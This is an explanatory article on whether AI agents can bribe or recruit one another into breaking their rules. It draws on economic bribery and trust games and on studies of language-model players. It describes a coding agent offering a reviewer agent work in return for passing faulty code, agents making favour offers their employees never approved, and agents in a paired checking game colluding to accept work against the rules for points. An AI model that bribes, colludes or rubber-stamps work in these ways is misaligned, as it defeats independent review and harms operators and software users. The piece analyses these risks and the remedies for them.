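# Can one AI agent bribe or recruit another into breaking its rules?

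## What a bribe between AI agents is, and how it can be tested

One AI agent bribes another when it offers something of value to get the other to break a rule it should follow. An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools, messages or game moves, under instructions from an operator. The operator is the person or organisation whose rules and goals the agent should serve. Economists have studied bribery between people in laboratory games since about 2000, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers ran experiments with language models as the players.

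Suppose a software team runs two agents. One writes code, and the other checks it against the specification and passes or rejects it. The reviewer also has a set of tests to write by the end of the same day. The code has a fault, and before the review begins, the coding agent offers to write half of the reviewer's tests in return for a pass. The reviewer can refuse, take the help and reject the code anyway, or take the help and pass the code. Passing it harms the operator and whoever ends up running the software.

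Agents already review one another in roughly this way. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes OpenTerminalAgent, a program by Bowen Xu that runs Codex, Claude, Kimi and other coding agents behind one interface, and explains how one company's model can review work another company's model has just finished. The paper treats such a review as trustworthy only if the system can show, among other things, that the reviewer came from a different provider and drew on a separate usage allowance. A side payment gets around that kind of independence, because even a reviewer from a different company has a stake in the verdict if it gains something from it.

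Agents also offer one another favours unprompted, though the known cases are mild. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company workspace in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the employees privately refused to work with the same colleague, so their agents competed for the one task that avoided him. Of 180 such agents, 31 offered the rival agent's employee a favour that no employee had approved, such as a review or a handover. The rate varied a good deal by model, and agents running on claude-opus-5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases, while agents running on gpt-5.6-sol made none. Few of the offers were conditional on the other side giving way, and the recipient cited an offer among its reasons for conceding in only one run.

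### Bribes, trades and recruitment

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a bribe, but *Bribery and Business* (Drake, 2021) finds three elements that their accounts share: a payment, an intention behind it, and some wrongdoing that the briber wants to bring about. The payment need not be money. In Drake's example, a business person offers a politician free specialist consulting in exchange for a changed vote, and the offer counts as a bribe even if no consulting takes place.

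The accounts differ on what the recipient must do wrong. Some philosophers count any improper act. Others require the recipient to act against the interest of a principal, someone the recipient works for, and a larger group require a breach of the duties of the recipient's office or role. Statutes vary too, but Dahan Katz and Libson (2024), in *The Impact of the Size of Bribes on Criminal Sanctions*, find that they share a common core, in which the recipient accepts, or agrees to accept, something of value in exchange for furthering the briber's interest by violating a duty of office or position. The position doesn't have to be a public office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bettor who bribes a boxer to lose a fight.

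For AI agents the role-based account is the convenient one, because the operator's instructions set the role. A side offer, then, is anything of value that one agent offers another outside the arrangement the operator set up, and a bribe is a side offer made to obtain a favour that breaks the recipient's duty. Plenty of side offers are harmless. If the coding agent had offered to write tests so that the reviewer would look at its code before lunch instead of after, and the review itself stayed honest, the two agents would simply have traded. (Among humans this can shade into what Drake calls a grease payment, which rewards an official for doing a duty faster. A bribe rewards an official for not doing it.)

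The favours in *Trilemma* are a borderline case. An agent that accepted one would have given up what its own employee wanted, which looks like a breach on the principal-based account. But the employee had only told it to get the work staffed, and it could only do that by conceding.

Recruitment means using argument, pressure or example, without payment, to get another agent to join in breaking a rule. The coding agent might argue that the fault is harmless, point out that every other reviewer lets such faults through, or threaten to report the reviewer's own mistakes. Drake distinguishes threats from bribes because an extortionist offers nothing of value and only threatens to make the target worse off. A threat meant to get an agent to break a rule counts as pressure, and so as recruitment.

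Agents can also break a rule together without paying or persuading each other. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a game in which two agents check each other's work, and each may accept a piece of work only after seeing the other's complete log of tool calls. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the channel between the agents carries only 200 characters at a time, so the agents must reject the work to stay within the rules. But the reward is 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the other agent did its task correctly, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. When both agents accept, both have broken the rule, but their points come from the experimenter rather than from each other.

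That is defection (acting against the operator's rules or the group's interest for private or shared gain), but it isn't bribery. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for cooperation among AI systems that people do not want, and lists it with miscoordination and conflict as one of the main ways groups of agents fail. Either a bribe or a shared incentive can lead to collusion, and an operator who wants to stop it has to know which one is causing it, because blocking every payment between Cahyono's two agents would not have changed what they did.

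Experiments on bribery need to distinguish acceptance, which is taking the offer, from compliance, which is doing the favour the offer was meant to secure. In ordinary moral talk, people treat the two as the same, and Drake holds that a person who accepts a bribe has at least implicitly agreed to do the wrong act. But in an experiment, an agent can accept without complying. If a reviewer takes help with its tests and then rejects the faulty code, the software's users are no worse off. An experiment that counts only acceptances will therefore overstate the damage.

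### The bribery game

Economists study bribes with a short game. One player offers a bribe, and a second player accepts or refuses it and then picks an honest or a corrupt action. The corrupt action harms outsiders. In *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), the first player represents a firm that wants a permit or a contract, and the second represents a public official.

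The briber may offer any whole number of points up to 9, and pays a fee of 2 points for making an offer, whether or not the official accepts it. If the official accepts, the experimenters triple the amount, reasoning that a given sum is worth more to an official than to a firm. The official then chooses between two options. Option X, the honest one, gives the briber and the official 36 points each. Option Y gives the briber 56 points and the official 30, and takes 3 points from each of the 16 other participants in the room. The payoffs for an offer of 6 points are as follows.

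| What happens | Briber | Official | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer, official chooses X | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Offer refused, official chooses X | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Offer accepted, official chooses X | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Offer accepted, official chooses Y | 48 | 48 | −3 |

The first and last rows show that the briber and the official each gain 12 points from a completed bribe, 24 in total, while the outsiders lose 48. Economists call that loss a negative externality, a harm that an exchange does to people outside it.

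The last two rows show that once the official has the money, choosing X, the honest option, earns 54 points and choosing Y earns 48. An official who cares only about points therefore keeps the bribe and acts honestly, and a briber who foresees this offers nothing. In theory, repeating the game does not help, at least when both players know which round is the last. The bribe fails in the last round, so in the round before it the official has no future bribes to protect by returning the favour, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Abbink and colleagues prove this for the thirty-round game that their participants played. Bribes do work among real people, however, so something outside this calculation must sustain them. The usual explanation is reciprocity, which means returning a favour although nothing enforces the return.

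Later experiments separate accepting a bribe from acting on it, or add more roles. In a laboratory study of officials' wages, van Veldhuizen let officials accept a bribe and then choose between a neutral action and a corrupt one that harmed a charity. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) uses an investor, a public servant and a passive third person who makes no decisions and loses money when the servant accepts a bribe. One treatment adds a monitor who can report bribery attempts, at a cost to the monitor. In the code review, the coding agent is the investor, the reviewer is the public servant, the software's users are the passive third person, and a program that watches the agents' messages could serve as the monitor.

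### The public-goods game

Bribes can also go to someone who hands out punishments, and for that case researchers start from a different game. In a public-goods game each member of a group receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Player $i$ ends the round with

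$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \rho \sum_j c_j$$

where $e$ is the starting amount, $c_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, the sum runs over everybody's contributions, and $\rho$ is what each player gets back for every point in the pool. The game is a dilemma when $\rho$ is below 1 but $\rho$ times the number of players is above 1. A contributed point then loses money for the contributor and makes money for the group.

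Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran a game of this kind with five language-model players, who each started with 10 points, and values of $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.7. When $\rho$ is 0.5 and all five contribute everything, the pool holds 50 points and each player ends with 25. If one player contributes nothing, the pool holds 40. The four contributors end with 20 each, and the fifth ends with 30, because it gets 20 and keeps its original 10. The fifth player is a free rider, a group member who contributes nothing and still shares the benefit. It gains 5 points by holding back, and the other four lose a total of 20.

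A common remedy for free riding is to appoint a leader, a player who can fine the others. A fine of 6 points leaves the free rider with 24, less than the 25 it would have had by contributing. But the fine is removed from the game rather than given to the leader, so the free rider could offer the leader 1 point not to impose it. If the leader accepts, the free rider ends with 29 points and the leader with 21 instead of 20, while the other members lose their protection against free riding.

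Baltaji and Varshney adapted a human game in which a leader who accepted a payment could not also fine the payer. They dropped that restriction, so their leaders can keep the point and still fine the free rider. This lets them measure acceptance and leniency separately.

### When a bribe pays

Two comparisons, one for each side, cover most of what can make a bribe succeed or fail. The recipient gains from taking the offer and complying, compared with refusing it, if

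$$b + V > k + pF + m$$

Here $b$ is what the offer is worth to the recipient and $V$ is the value of future dealings with the briber. On the other side, $k$ is the cost of doing the favour, $p$ is the chance of detection, $F$ is the penalty, and $m$ is the weight that the recipient gives to the rules and to the harm done to others. The briber gains from making the offer if

$$qv > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the recipient complies, $v$ is what the favour is worth to the briber, and $c$ is the price, meaning what the offer costs the briber to provide.

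In the code review example, with invented numbers, half a set of tests is worth 6 points to the reviewer. If it passes faulty code, it loses the 2 points it would have earned for a correct verdict. The operator spot-checks one review in ten and deducts 30 points for a bad one, an expected loss of 3 points. The weight on rules and harm is 2, which brings the total against taking the bribe to 7. If the two agents will never meet again, the reviewer refuses, because 6 is less than 7. If it expects further help worth 3 points from the coding agent, the total in favor rises to 9 and it complies. If the operator then checks one review in five, the total against rises to 10 and the reviewer refuses again.

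The coding agent values a pass at 20 points and uses 5 points' worth of effort on the tests, so it gains on average from offering if the reviewer is more than 25% likely to comply. If the coding agent also faces the same one-in-ten chance of being checked and losing 30 points for offering, whether or not the reviewer complies, that likelihood must be above 40%.

The first inequality also gives the smallest offer that could work. With future dealings worth 3 points and one check in ten, that offer is 4 points. Dahan Katz and Libson call such a threshold the reservation price, a term from economics. They argue that an official with a low reservation price is more dangerous because they are easier to bribe and willing to do great harm for little. The argument seems to apply equally to a reviewing agent that passes faulty code in return for a thank-you.

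The inequality compares refusing the offer with taking it and complying, but the reviewer's decision also depends on the order of events. If the coding agent writes the tests before the verdict, the reviewer has its 6 points whatever it does next, and $b$ drops out of the decision. The reviewer then weighs 3 points of future help against 7 points of loss and risk, so it does best to keep the tests and reject the code. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) models this case. The official in the model always takes the bribe, but returns the favour only if a "reciprocity bonus", such as a good reputation with the briber or the pull of a social norm, is at least as large as the chance of detection times the penalty for returning the favour. If the coding agent instead writes the tests after the verdict, the reviewer must trust it to deliver. In either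 order, the agent that goes first can't rely on a court to enforce the deal.

Most remedies change one or two of these variables. Staff rotation lowers $V$ because a briber cannot count on meeting the same official again. Audits raise $p$, and fines raise $F$. Wording that makes it clearer that the act is wrong may raise $m$. Each of these remedies also lowers $q$ if the briber notices it.

The terms describe an AI agent's behaviour and make no claim about its motives, although for people they stand for things they want or fear. The agent's "payoff" is often only a number that its prompt tells it to maximise. For example, Baltaji and Varshney instruct every model player to maximise its own final payoff, in points that can't be exchanged for anything. Similarly, $m$ is whatever the other terms fail to explain about a refusal, not a measure of conscience. If a reviewer starts to comply only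 at an offer of 9 points, when 4 would have covered everything else, then $m$ is 5 more than the experimenter had assumed. If an agent refuses every offer, its $m$ is too large to measure. If its behaviour stays the same when $p$ goes from 1% to 50%, it is not responding to $p$, so the inequality describes it badly.

Intention needs similar handling. Drake's definition requires a briber who in some sense knows that the favour would be wrong, and nobody can confidently tell whether a language model knows this. Taraz and colleagues had the same problem with deception and defined it by what an agent systematically does, without reference to intent. A test for bribery can likewise check whether an offer is conditional on a breach of duty, and whether agents that receive such offers break the rule more often than agents that don't.

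An agent that takes a bribe when instructed to maximise points is partly following its prompt, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of corruptibility than the same act by an agent told to put the group first. The agents in *Trilemma* had no explicit payoff, so a scoring rule cannot explain their offers, but there are also no point values to enter in the inequalities.

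## Why a bribe works when nothing enforces it

An official who has already received a bribe gains most by keeping it and acting honestly anyway. A firm that deals with the same official repeatedly can threaten to stop paying if the official doesn't return the favor, but this threat doesn't work between selfish players who both know which round is the last.

### The argument from the last round

Abbink and colleagues start their proof at the end of the game and work towards the beginning, a method called backward induction.

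In round 30 the official gets 36 points for option X, the honest one, and 30 for option Y, the one the firm wants. The choice can't be rewarded or punished in a later round, so the official chooses X, however large the bribe was. The firm offers nothing, because it would lose at least the 2-point fee by making an offer and couldn't change the official's choice.

In round 29 the official would give up 6 points only if something later depended on it. The firm can punish an X only by withholding its offer in round 30, which it will do anyway. So the official chooses X again, and the firm again has no reason to make an offer. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

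The result depends mainly on the firm's inability to threaten the official. An official who refuses every offer and always chooses X is sure of 36 points a round, which is also what the official earns once the bribes have stopped. In some other repeated games, players can threaten each other with something worse than the ordinary outcome, and that can sustain cooperation for most of a game with a known end. Because the firm has no such threat, the result holds for every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

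The argument does need a last round that both sides can see coming. Suppose instead that after each round the pair meets again with probability $\delta$, and that the firm pays $t$ points every round until the official first chooses X, then never pays again. An official who keeps the deal earns $30 + 3t$ per round, because the experimenters triple the bribe. One who cheats earns $36 + 3t$ once and 36 from then on. Keeping the deal is better if

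$$\frac{30+3t}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 36+3t+\frac{36\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 2/t$. For a bribe of 6 points, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. For a bribe of 3 points it takes two in three. So two entirely selfish players can keep a corrupt deal going for as long as neither knows when their dealings will end. A coding agent and a reviewing agent that an operator leaves running side by side may well be in that position. Two agents that the operator starts for a single task and then shuts down are not.

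### Thirty rounds with the same partner

Abbink and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Bonn in November 1998 and published it in a journal in 2002. Most players were students, most commonly of law or economics. The researchers randomly assigned each player to be a firm or an official and kept the same pairs for all thirty rounds. The players knew the number of rounds, so by the argument above nobody should have paid anything. The instructions referred to "player 1", "player 2" and transfers, and never mentioned bribes.

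In one treatment, each choice of Y harmed the 16 other people in the room, with the payoffs already described. In a control treatment it harmed nobody. Eighteen pairs played each version. (A third version added a small risk of expulsion, which reduced bribery.)

| | Y harms nobody | Y harms 16 others |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in points | 4.58 | 4.52 |
| Rounds in which the official chose Y | 64.5% | 65.0% |
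| Correlation across pairs between average offer and share of Y choices | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| How much more the firm offered after a Y than after an X, in points | 2.16 | 3.30 |

The most common offer in both versions was 6 points, which leaves the firm and the official with 48 each if the official accepts and chooses Y. Officials typically chose Y after large offers and X after small ones or none, but pairs varied widely. In the version with harm, one firm offered 0.3 points on average and its official chose Y in 13% of rounds, while another offered 5.8 points on average and its official chose Y in 97%.

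Bribing was also profitable for the firms. A Y is worth 20 points more to a firm than an X, and firms in the version with harm got a Y about two-thirds of the time. That is an average gain of about 13 points a round, while their offers and fees cost them at most 6.5. A firm that followed the theory and offered nothing would probably have done worse.

Abbink and colleagues plot refusals by size of offer and give no overall acceptance rate. Officials often refused small offers, even in the two versions where refusing only meant giving up free points. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these officials were signaling to the firm that it had offered too little, and didn't want to look as if they were taking the money and cheating. So an AI agent that turns down a small side offer may be honest, or it may be holding out for a larger one.

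Average offers and corrupt choices were almost identical whether or not bribes harmed other players, and so was their course over time. Both climbed for about ten rounds, levelled off, and fell in the last few. Yet if all nine pairs in a room completed a 6-point bribe, each player would gain 12 points from their own deal and lose 24 because of the other eight. Everyone would have been better off without bribes, but each pair did better by bribing, given what the others were doing.

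Abbink and colleagues conclude that campaigns that remind officials of the damage they do may not achieve much. This result seems to be weak support for that conclusion. With 18 pairs per version and so much variation between them, the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly 20 percentage points in the rate of corrupt choices, in either direction. The victims were also anonymous, most of them were probably bribing or taking bribes themselves, and nobody learned during the game how much damage the other pairs had done. Barr and Serra later retested the effect of harm with a different game.

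### Gratitude or greed

An official may return a favour because they feel they owe it, or because they want another bribe. Both motives look like reciprocity from the outside, and the Bonn game doesn't distinguish between them.

Officials in the experiment may well have returned favours out of self-interest. An official who chose Y gave up 6 points. In the version with harm, firms then offered 3.30 points more on average than they did after an X, which tripling turns into 9.9 points for an official who accepts. The same calculation gives about 6.5 points in the control version. So on average, the larger offer in the next round more than made up for the 6 points, though these are averages over firms and don't prove that any particular Y caused the larger offer that followed. The fall in the last rounds is also consistent with self-interest, because keeping the firm happy is worth less by round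 29, while gratitude for a bribe just received has no obvious reason to fade.

A selfish official who expects no further bribes and feels no gratitude would keep the money and deliver nothing. Graf Lambsdorff and Frank (2010), in *Bribing versus gift-giving*, call this opportunism. In their study, students playing public servants could choose opportunism, return the favour by delivering a contract, or blow the whistle. Purely selfish players would be expected to choose opportunism.

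In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen designed an experiment to separate greed from gratitude. Two people compete for a prize, a referee picks the winner, and both competitors can bribe the referee. The referee keeps only the winner's bribe in one treatment and both bribes in the other.

Suppose the better competitor offers the referee 2 points and the worse one offers 5. If the referee can keep only the winner's bribe, picking the worse competitor earns 3 points more, so greed and gratitude are both reasons to make the wrong decision. If the referee keeps both bribes, the total is 7 points either way, so greed is no reason to pick one over the other, but a grateful referee would still lean towards the competitor who gave more.

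Gneezy and colleagues found that bribes distorted referees' judgement only when the money depended on the verdict. They got the same result outside the laboratory, in a market in India.

This is good evidence that greed alone can make a bribe work, but it is a hard test for gratitude, because a referee who holds bribes from both competitors owes something to each, and the two debts may largely cancel. That problem doesn't arise when only one competitor gives a bribe.

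In the code review, a reviewer that already has its tests keeps them whatever it decides, like a referee who keeps both bribes. If greed explains why bribes work, promising the tests in return for a pass is therefore more dangerous than giving them upfront, provided the reviewer believes the promise.

### Gifts and rewards at someone else's expense

Gifts seem to influence people even when they come without conditions. *Delegation and Rewards* (Vetter, 2012) describes an experiment by Malmendier and Schmidt in which a decision-maker bought a product from one of two producers on behalf of a principal. One producer, chosen at random, could give the decision-maker a small gift. Decision-makers became significantly more likely to choose that producer's product, even when the other product had the higher expected payoff, and most of them understood what the gift was for.

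Vetter's own experiment reversed the order, with the favour coming before any reward. He put 117 students in Munich into groups of three. One player in each group, the decision-maker, always earned 100 points and chose whether to give the other two 100 points each or to split the points unequally, for example 160 and 40. The players first made twelve such choices without knowing that rewards would follow. Decision-makers picked the unequal split in only 14% of cases, mainly when it raised the total.

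Vetter then told the players that the decision-maker could replace this first choice with player 2's, but not player 3's, which made player 2 the lobbyist. Players 2 and 3 could also send the decision-maker up to 25 points, which the experimenter tripled, but they didn't have to send any.

Decision-makers could easily guess what the lobbyist wanted. Lobbyists had chosen the unequal split about 90% of the time when it favoured them, and 3% of the time when it didn't. Even so, decision-makers who had originally chosen equality handed over the decision in 39% of cases. Decision-makers in general handed over the decision significantly more often when the unequal split favoured the lobbyist, and more often when they expected a reward for an unequal outcome.

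Lobbyists did send rewards. Decision-makers could expect about 18 points after an unequal outcome and about 7 after an equal one. Lobbyists sent nothing in 64% of cases after an equal outcome, but in only 29% after an unequal one that favoured them. They also sent more when they believed the decision-maker had handed them the decision. Of the 78 players who could send rewards, 18 never sent anything.

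Greed can't explain those payments. Vetter gave the players no information about each other's actions while the experiment ran, so paying could not earn a lobbyist any future goodwill. But most of what the decision-makers did fits the expectation of being paid. It seems a corrupt exchange can work when one side acts from gratitude and the other from greed, as long as the greedy side expects the gratitude.

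Vetter also compared groups that stayed together with groups that changed every round, and found no effect on how often decision-makers gave up the decision. However, Abbink later found that corruption in the Bonn game's bribery setting fell when partners changed. The results probably differ because Vetter's players never learned what their partners had done, so a fixed partner was in practice no different from a stranger.

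### Whether AI agents return favours

The evidence on AI agents is thin, and most of it comes from games in which returning a favour hurts nobody, whereas a bribe harms an outsider. Baltaji and Varshney's experiment comes closest to actual bribery because it includes payments to the leader who hands out fines. The other experiments mostly use the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the other player decides how much to send back. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender sends nothing, by the same logic as in the bribery game.

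People who play the trust game repeatedly behave much as the Bonn bribers did. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) cites a 2004 experiment by Cochard and colleagues in which the amounts sent and the share returned both rose over time, though trust tended to collapse towards the end. But Abbink and colleagues cite a 25-round version in which players trusted and returned money at first, then did so less.

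Early chatbots gave mixed results. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play the game between November 2023 and January 2024, both in a single round and over six rounds with the same partner. All three exchanged money even in the single round. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more when the game was repeated, but Bard did not. Telling a model to play a selfish or an unselfish person made more difference than the choice of model or version of the game. Each chatbot played both sides of the game itself, in batches within one conversation, which is very different from two separate agents dealing with each other.

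In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language models simulating people sent and returned steadily more over seven rounds, without the sharp drop at the end that is common among people. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models mostly invested nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half. Averaging such choices can suggest fine gradations of trust that don't appear in any single run.

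Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on memory in *The Memory Curse*. They ran seven open-weight models in repeated games of up to 500 rounds, always with the same partner, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. They prompted the agents to maximise their long-term reward and told them the chance of another round was 99%. These are the rates of cooperation in the trust game.

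| Model | No past rounds visible | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9% | 28.7% | 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4% | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.6% | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

Without memory, the agents hardly cooperated, although they knew they would almost certainly meet again. That matches Vetter's result with people. Having a lasting partner makes little difference to an agent that can't see what the partner did. Showing the agents two past rounds raised cooperation in every model, but showing them eighty lowered it again in most models, in several cases nearly to the level without memory.

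We can't conclude that a long memory protects against bribery. Liu and colleagues kept the record at eighty rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. The content of the original record had reduced cooperation, because an occasional betrayal led to retaliation that stayed in view for many rounds. A briber and a reviewer who had always kept their side of the deal would have no betrayals on record, so a long memory might well make their arrangement more stable.

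Reasoning reduced cooperation, at least in some settings. With eighty rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of cases when it had to write out its reasoning first, and in every case when it only had to state a decision. The kind of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public-goods game, and its cooperation in the trust game, again with eighty rounds in view, rose from 35% to 100%.

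None of this is evidence of gratitude, because with a 99% chance of another round, even a selfish agent has a reason to keep a profitable exchange going, as the calculation with $\delta$ showed for bribes. To find out whether agents return favours for any other reason, an experimenter has to remove the prospect of future rounds.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar situation. In its donation game, one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit, and no two agents ever meet twice. The agents' prompts told them to pursue their own interest. The paper proves, by the same backward induction as in the bribery game, that selfish agents never donate when they know which round is last. In the open-ended version, they also don't donate if only the two agents involved see what happened.

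Four reasoning models never donated in that open-ended version, as the theory predicts. The four chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, were less consistent. GPT-4o Mini donated in 36% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%, while the other two never donated. When the game had a known end, donations almost disappeared. The students in Bonn also knew when their game would end, but they paid and returned bribes for most of thirty rounds. The comparison is loose, because the students had fixed partners and were not told to be selfish, but these reasoning models seem to follow the theory much more closely than people do.

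Zhu and colleagues then let agents post a message to the whole group about each donation or refusal they received. In the open-ended game, the reasoning models now donated in 69% to 100% of cases. In theory, agents can sustain donations if the weight they give the next round, relative to the present one, is at least the donation's cost divided by its benefit. The same condition gives $\delta \ge 2/t$ in the bribery game, where the favour costs the official 6 points and the bribe is worth $3t$. Raising the weight on the future also generally increased donations, especially among the reasoning models.

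A reasoning model that meets a briber once, and whose dealings stay private, would probably take the tests and reject the code. But gossip gave agents who never met twice a reason to help one another, and a reputation for honouring side deals could do the same for bribers whose partners keep changing. In a related test, Zhu and colleagues planted two agents that never donated, praised each other falsely and criticised the rest. With most models, the pair ended up with less than the honest agents, because the others checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping them. That defence worked against agents that failed to return favours, so it might not stop a briber that reliably returns them.

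## Whether calling it a bribe, or seeing the harm, changes behaviour

The students in the Bonn bribery game read about transfers and options X and Y, never about bribes. They made corrupt choices just as often when those choices hurt other people in the room as when they didn't. Perhaps they didn't think of their choices as corrupt. If so, an operator could easily discourage bribes between its agents by making sure the agents recognise them. In the recipient's inequality, using the word "bribe" would raise $m$, the weight given to rules and harm, without changing any payoff.

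### Renaming the Bonn game

Experimental economists usually write neutral instructions because small changes in wording can have large effects. *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment* (Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt, 2002) gives two examples. Players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, cooperated less when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" than when they called it the "Community Game". In a trust game, players were more than twice as trustworthy when the instructions called the other player a "partner" rather than an "opponent". Instructions that describe a game as corruption should affect behaviour much more than either of these changes.

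Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt tested whether loaded wording changes behaviour in the Bonn game. They used the version where every accepted bribe carries a 0.3% risk that both players lose all their earnings and drop out. Eighteen pairs played thirty rounds with instructions that described player 1 as a firm that wanted to run a plant that would harm the public, and player 2 as a public official. The instructions described choosing Y as granting permission for the plant, and called the transfer a "private payment". The comparison group was the 18 pairs who had already played the same version with neutral wording.

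Hennig-Schmidt and Geng (2014), in *Sensitivity to Corruption*, repeated the comparison at a university in northern China, again with 18 pairs for each wording.

| | Bonn, neutral | Bonn, loaded | China, neutral | China, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in points | 2.93 | 2.56 | 2.51 | 1.94 |
| Offers accepted | 88% | 79% | 78% | 59% |
| Rounds in which the official granted the permission | 43% | 32% | 41% | 21% |

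(The Bonn acceptance rates count all offers together, while the Chinese ones are averages over officials.)

None of the differences in Bonn was statistically significant, and Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt found no strong evidence of a wording effect. In China the fall in acceptance was just significant (p = 0.047) and the fall in permissions was just short of significant (p = 0.064). The change in what firms offered could easily have been chance.

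The two results are compatible. Permissions fell by 11 percentage points in Bonn and by 20 in China. The Bonn experiment had so few pairs, with so much variation between them, that its data fit anything from a rise of about 10 points to a fall of more than 30. A rough pooling of the two experiments gives a fall of about 16 points, plus or minus 14. Loaded wording most likely has a moderate effect on officials that neither experiment was large enough to measure well.

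Hennig-Schmidt and Geng prefer a cultural explanation. In China's guanxi networks, which are built on long relationships and returned favours, a neutral "transfer" may feel like the start of a normal obligation, while the loaded wording makes it seem corrupt. That may be true, but the gap between 11 and 20 points is too small to establish that the two countries differ at all.

Some of the extra refusals in Bonn may have happened because firms changed their offers. Firms offered the equal split of 6 points 64% of the time under neutral wording but 46% under loaded wording, when they made more small offers instead. Officials refuse small offers more often under either wording. They refused 9% of 6-point offers under neutral wording and 14% under loaded wording, a smaller gap than for all offers combined. An operator who looks only at how often its agents refuse could therefore miss any effect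 a warning has on the offers.

Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt suggest several reasons why the effect was not larger. The one that seems most relevant to AI agents is that the neutrally worded game already resembles bribery. A player makes a payment before a decision, the decision goes the payer's way, and bystanders lose money. Anyone who understands the rules can see that without a story about a polluting plant. The players also had thirty rounds to get used to the game, and wording probably matters less as they gain experience.

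Neither experiment called the payment a bribe. The loaded instructions described private payments that could be "discovered" and for which the players would be "punished". This wording strongly suggests bribery, but a firm or an official could still think of the payment as something else.

### Victims who cannot bribe back

A third experiment used the word "bribe" and also varied the harm. For *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery in a petty corruption experiment*, Barr and Serra (2008) recruited 195 Oxford students. One third played private citizens, one third public officials, and one third "other members of society", who waited while the others decided. Each student played once.

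The citizen and the official start with 35 points each. The citizen can offer a bribe of 1 to 20 points, and loses 1 point by making an offer. If the official accepts, the citizen automatically gets a service worth 16 points, and the official loses 5 points by providing it. So if the official accepts a bribe of 10 points, both end with 40. Unlike in the Bonn game, the official can't accept the bribe without providing the service, so neither side has to trust the other.

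Each session had five of these bystanders, and every completed bribe took either 1 or 4 points from each of them, depending on the treatment. Together they lost 5 points per bribe in the low-harm version and 20 in the high-harm version, while the citizen and the official together gained 10 in both. About half of the sessions used neutral labels such as "Player A" and "offer", and the rest used "private citizen", "public official" and "bribe".

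Barr and Serra also asked each official to state in advance which of the possible bribes they would accept. This identified the lowest bribe each official would accept and the officials who would accept none.

| Wording | Loss to each bystander | Citizens who offered nothing | Officials who would refuse every bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 point | 7% | 0% |
| Neutral | 4 points | 13% | 20% |
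| Corruption | 1 point | 20% | 13% |
| Corruption | 4 points | 55% | 35% |

Greater harm discouraged both citizens and officials. With the two wordings combined, the share of citizens who offered nothing rose from 13% to 37%, and the share of officials who refused everything rose from 7% to 29%. Both changes were significant.

The wording had a clear effect only on the citizens. With the two levels of harm combined, 10% of them offered nothing under neutral wording and 40% under corruption wording. Among officials, the share who refused everything rose from 10% to 26%, an increase that was not quite significant even at the 10% level. Barr and Serra conclude that framing has no effect on acceptance, but a sample of 65 officials is too small to show that. The 16-point rise is compatible with no effect, and also with an effect as large as the one on citizens.

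Only the combination made a large difference to citizens. More than half of them offered nothing when the instructions called the payment a bribe and each bystander stood to lose 4 points, compared with a fifth or fewer in the other three groups. Perhaps a label works best when it points to visible damage, but each group had only 15 to 20 citizens, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Among officials willing to accept some bribe, the average asking price was about 7.5 points, and it stayed between 7.1 and 8 in all four groups. A selfish official would accept 6, which leaves a profit of 1. Harm, and possibly wording, seems to have made some officials refuse any bribe without much changing what the others asked for. So a warning doesn't seem to raise $m$ a little for everybody. If AI agents were similar, a briber who met a refusal would gain little by raising the offer but a lot by trying another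 agent.

Barr and Serra give a convincing reason why harm to others affected behaviour in Oxford but not in Bonn. The victims in Bonn were probably bribing too, so players had little reason to spare them, whereas the bystanders in Oxford could not harm anyone. Repetition may also matter, because an official in Bonn who refused a bribe out of concern for others risked a profitable relationship, while one in Oxford gave up a single payment.

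However, Barr and Serra cite another experiment with passive victims, by Cameron, Chaudhuri, Erkal and Gangadharan, which found no effect from raising the harm to a third party. It used a similar game, with participants who were not students.

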